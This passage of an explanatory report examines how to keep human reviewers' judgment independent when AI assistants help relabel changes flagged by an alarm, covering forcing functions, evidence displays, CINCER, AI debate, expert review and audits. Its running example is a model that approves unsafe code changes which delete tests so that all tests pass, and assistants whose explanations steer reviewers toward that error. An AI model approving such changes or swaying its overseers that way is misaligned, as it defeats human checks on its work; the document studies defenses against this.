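A small collection can rule out a severe fault but not a moderate one. If the assistant makes no mistakes on 30 unsafe changes, we can be 95% confident only that its true error rate on such changes is below about 10%. With 60 changes, the limit is about 5%. A collection this small can still distinguish the two assistants in the earlier example, which wrongly approve 20% and 90% of unsafe changes.

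Reviewers should label the same changes without an assistant's help, so that the company can count the errors that reviewers and each assistant share. If two assistants are equally accurate, the company should prefer the one that is wrong less often on the changes that reviewers misjudge.

Changes built around a suspected rule can't reveal a fault that nobody suspects, so the company should add a random sample of real flagged changes that engineers have read in full. This sample may contain few examples of any one fault, but it can reveal faults even if the developers are wrong about why the model failed. The company will also need a new sample whenever the alarm begins to flag a different kind of change, because an assistant that did well on deleted tests may fail on the next problem.

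## Ways of showing AI help that keep the labeler's judgment separate

Even a well-tested assistant can be wrong, so the company should also limit the harm from its errors by changing what reviewers see and when they see it. The company can make these changes with any assistant, but some do little against a failed mapping that the assistant shares with the model.

### Labeling before seeing any help

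The reviewer can label each flagged change before seeing the assistant's explanation. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes how researchers already collect such first answers to measure how much AI help steers people. A company can use its reviewers' first answers as labels, since the explanation of that change hasn't influenced them.

A requirement like this is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), such steps reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But in a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that came from AI recommendations.

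People also give up correct first answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, discussed them with an AI adviser that argued for a randomly assigned answer, and judged them again. In 140 sessions, the person was right at first and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. In about half of these, the person's final answer was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found that final judgments moved more than halfway toward an AI's prediction, and that the pull existed whether or not the AI was accurate.

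The first label therefore protects the training data only if the company trains on it. In the earlier calculation, reviewers who adopted the sibling's verdict half the time called 60% of unsafe changes safe. Recording a first label may not change that rate if the company still trains on the final labels, but training on the first labels lowers it to 30%. However, ignoring every revision would also discard correct ones. When participants in the COVID-19 study were wrong at first and the adviser was right, they switched to the right answer 75% of the time. A reasonable compromise is to keep both labels and have someone else decide when they differ.

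Labeling before seeing the AI's help takes time, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective forcing functions the most frustrating. Early help can also be useful. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial, clinicians scored 85% on diagnostic cases when they saw an AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI scored 87% alone and the clinicians scored 75% without it, so following it early usually helped, though it may not help on flagged inputs.

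The failed mapping can still affect the first label. For example, the labeling tool might display the model's original approval, or reviewers may have read so many of the assistant's explanations that they judge changes by its rule even without its help.

### Evidence without a verdict

The assistant can also show facts and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared nine forms of help with no help. Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. Depending on the group, an AI fact-checker showed them search results, quotes from web pages, its reasoning, its verdict, its confidence, or some combination of these. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, on which the fact-checker was least confident, and it was right on only 60.5% of those. This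 task is unusually close to relabeling flagged inputs, although a model with a failed mapping may be confident when it is wrong.

Search results with selected quotes were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. When the AI fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, so the evidence did no measurable harm. Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when the AI was wrong.

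The benefit didn't last. By a later round, practice had raised participants' unaided accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence then made no significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, made people significantly worse. A company that adopts this kind of help would have to keep checking whether its reviewers still benefit.

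People also have to look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants decided whether to accept an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites or do more research. They could open two documents for each claim without leaving the page. Participants reported using this evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. But seeing a written explanation reduced the share of participants who opened every document from 83% to between 55% and 57%.

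Participants accepted 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Everyone could read the documents, so we don't know how many wrong verdicts they would have accepted without them. The researchers had also chosen the documents and hidden their sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of reliability.

A serious weakness of this safeguard is that an assistant with the failed mapping will select what is important under its own concept. For a change that deletes a test, it might show the test report, in which every line is accurate and every test passes. Hiding the assistant's verdict then makes little difference, because the reviewer can easily infer it from the report.

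The company can reduce this risk by having a program collect the same evidence for every flagged change, such as the reason for the alarm, the complete list of changed files, and the number of tests that ran before and after the change. The assistant could add to this evidence but not remove any. The evidence also has to be quick to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task.

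### A past example that conflicts with the new label

Instead of presenting evidence about the new input, a system can show the labeler an old example that points the other way. Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, developed an early method of this kind, called CINCER, to find mistakes in human labels. It works as follows:

1. CINCER compares the person's label with the model's. If the model gives its own label a probability of 0.9 and the person's label 0.1, the gap is 0.8. A gap above a set threshold (0.2 in the experiments) makes the label suspicious.
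2. It searches the training data for the example that most supports the model's suspicion.
3. It shows the person both examples, and the person can correct either label or both.

For a new input *x* with the human label *y*, the search looks for the training example *k* that maximizes

P(*y* | *x*, model trained without *k*) − P(*y* | *x*, current model).

CINCER looks for the training example whose removal would most shift the model's prediction toward the person's label. It considers only examples that carry the label the model predicts. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long, so CINCER uses influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one example had slightly more or less weight.

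CINCER can uncover old labeling mistakes that cause the model to flag correct new labels as suspicious. When the researchers randomly corrupted 20% of the labels in several datasets, CINCER detected about 75% of the mislabeled examples, compared with 50% for the alternatives. Only about 5% of its questions involved no mislabeled example. But a mapping can fail even when no examples are mislabeled.

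Suppose a code change deletes a test, and a reviewer correctly labels it "unsafe". The failed model predicts "safe" with high confidence, so CINCER looks for an old example that supports the prediction. It finds a change that passed all its tests and that engineers correctly labeled "safe". Both labels are correct, and they seem to conflict only because the model treats the two changes as similar. Yet Teso and colleagues suggest that if the old label is correct, the new one is probably wrong. A reviewer who followed that advice would replace a correct label with a wrong one. If the reviewer had wrongly labeled the change "safe", the label would have matched the model's prediction, and CINCER would have shown nothing.

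The pair of examples can still help explain the model. A reviewer who asks why the model treats them as similar may notice that all tests passed in both cases but that one change had deleted a test. The labeling tool should therefore let reviewers answer that both labels are right, and send such pairs to the developers. Teso and colleagues suggested extending CINCER to show several old examples at once, which could help with systematic labeling errors. That might expose a batch of labels that reviewers changed under the model's influence, but it wouldn't fix how the model measures similarity.

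### Assistants that argue opposite sides

In a debate, two AI assistants argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. They hoped each debater would expose the flaws in the other's case, making false claims harder to defend than true ones.

Rahman and colleagues tested both debates and single advisers, as did Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants in the latter study judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology. In both studies, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

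| Correct human judgments | Before and after a debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

These results are encouraging, though the second row probably overstates the benefit. The debate group started worse than guessing, and its final lead of about nine points over the single-adviser group could be due to chance, since each group had only about 100 people. Jain and colleagues also tested a simple form of debate, in which people saw two opposing write-ups, and found no improvement. Participants may have ignored the write-ups because there was so much to read.

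Carro and colleagues got their best result, 65.3%, by combining people's separate judgments after a debate and giving more weight to the confident ones. Having people discuss the case with each other added nothing. So a company that assigns several reviewers to a flagged change should probably collect their labels separately.

Debaters can also win by rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of them, one side used a persuasive trick such as jargon or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

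The debaters in the COVID-19 study and in the one by Carro and colleagues were copies of the same model, so debates between copies can be useful. But the researchers always assigned one copy to defend the true answer, and the model presumably had the concepts it needed. Suppose the software company has two copies of the failed model debate a change that deletes a test. The copy arguing for "safe" cites the passing tests. The other copy has to find an objection, but its concept of safety gives it no reason to pick out the deleted test. It may complain about the code's style instead, and the reviewer may conclude there is no serious case against the change. The second copy could also happen to mention the deletion in a long list of complaints, which would help if the reviewer followed it up.

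Giving copies of a model different roles doesn't make their errors independent. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three copies of GPT-5.5 act as a skeptic, an advocate and a subject expert while judging whether a text supported a claim. The correlation between the skeptic's and the advocate's errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.98 across datasets. In the second round, the copies mostly repeated their earlier arguments. Ji also tried seven revised sets of role instructions, but 49 of 120 test cases came out wrong under the original instructions and every revision.

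Copies can still correct mistakes that only some of them make. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) reported an analysis in which discussion among three copies corrected a wrong majority 804 times and turned a right one wrong 251 times. But *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that debate among three AI agents consistently increased the number of questions on which all three gave the same wrong answer. If all the copies start with the same failed mapping, none has the right answer to share.

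In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found a condition under which AI criticism helped a weaker judge, and a company could check for it in advance. One model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems and critiqued them, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. Criticism helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognizing right and wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and none of the judges was human.

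Still, the condition makes sense for human reviewers. In the software example, the reviewer is right on 760 of the 1,000 flagged changes, the sibling on 610, and the separate assistant on 860, so only the separate assistant would make a useful critic by this standard. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique worked as well as a debate with rebuttals, and using one would save reviewers some reading. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that an AI judge can favor a debater built on the same model, so if the company uses an AI to judge a debate, the judge shouldn't be a sibling of either debater.

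### Settling disputes without the explanation

When the reviewer and the assistant disagree, the company can run a direct test or ask an expert. A persuasive explanation can't change the result of a direct test, such as running the old tests on the new code, but someone still has to choose the right test.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a labeling project that used experts this way. Annotators recorded their own judgments about the speakers of short texts before they saw a language model's output, and an expert later reviewed disagreements. The model's output sometimes included cues that people had missed, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggested that the speaker was a vegetarian.

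The expert should judge the input without seeing the assistant's verdict or explanation, because expertise only partly protects against being steered by them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. When later suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%. The company could also mix undisputed changes into the expert's cases, so that the expert can't tell from receiving a change that someone objected to it.

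How much this helps depends on the assistant. Suppose the reviewer in the software example labels all 1,000 flagged changes first, and an expert who is always right settles every disagreement between the reviewer and the assistant.

| | Separate assistant | Sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that go to the expert | 308 | 402 |
| Unsafe changes the expert keeps from being labeled "safe" | 96 | 12 |
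| Unsafe changes that keep the label "safe" | 24 | 108 |

The sibling gives the expert more work and exposes far fewer dangerous mistakes. In 252 of its 402 disputes, the reviewer had correctly rejected an unsafe change and the sibling called it safe. The expert never sees the 108 unsafe changes that both called safe, so the expert also needs a random sample of the changes on which the reviewer and the assistant agree.

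### An audit with unaided labels

To find out how strongly the assistant influences reviewers, the company can have people relabel a random share of the flagged changes without help. A program should choose these changes, because reviewers might otherwise pick the easy ones.

Suppose the company compares 200 changes labeled with the sibling's help to 200 labeled without it. If reviewers adopt the sibling's verdict half the time, the figures used earlier imply that they would call 76.5% of changes safe with help and 60% without. The company would find a statistically significant gap in about 95% of such audits.

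Ordinary quality checks may not reveal that AI suggestions are steering labelers. Schroeder and colleagues included questions with fairly clear answers to check that annotators understood the task. Annotators failed 11.6% of these checks. AI suggestions did not significantly change that rate, even though they changed the other labels a great deal.

The gap shows that the assistant changed the labels, but not whether it made them better or worse. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 flagged changes were really safe, instead of 600, and that reviewers working alone were too strict. A good assistant could then produce exactly the same gap:

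| Changes called safe | Harmful help (600 are safe) | Useful help (800 are safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | 480 safe + 120 unsafe = 600 | 560 safe + 40 unsafe = 600 |
| With help | 525 safe + 240 unsafe = 765 | 750 safe + 15 unsafe = 765 |

The lack of a gap isn't conclusive either. If reviewers adopted the separate assistant's verdict half the time, the share they called safe would rise only from 60% to 61%, even though their accuracy would rise from 76% to 81%. An assistant that caused errors in both directions could also leave the share nearly unchanged.

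So the company also needs some cases with known answers. For example, two reviewers, one with the sibling's help and one without, could label the same 125 flagged changes, and senior engineers could then read all of them in full. About 50 would be unsafe. The reviewer without help would call about 15 of those safe, and the reviewer with help about 30. An audit of this size would detect that difference nearly nine times out of ten. It would mainly take the engineers' time, but the company can use the same 125 changes to test new assistants.

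### When people can't judge the case alone

Most of these safeguards assume that reviewers can label well without help. Suppose reviewers working alone and the sibling each miss 90% of the changes that disable tests through a settings file. Having reviewers label before they see the AI's help would then produce mostly wrong labels on these changes, and an audit comparing labels with and without help would find no gap. Retraining on the unaided labels would teach the model the same mistake again, and taking a majority vote among more reviewers would make the labels wrong even more often.

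Reviewers may all miss the same thing, so their agreement doesn't rule out this problem. Cases with known answers can reveal it. If they do, the company needs to give reviewers better help, such as a count of the tests that ran, an expert with more time, or a separately trained assistant that points to something the reviewer can check. If none of these settles a case, the company can leave it out of the training data and stop the model from approving changes of that kind on its own.
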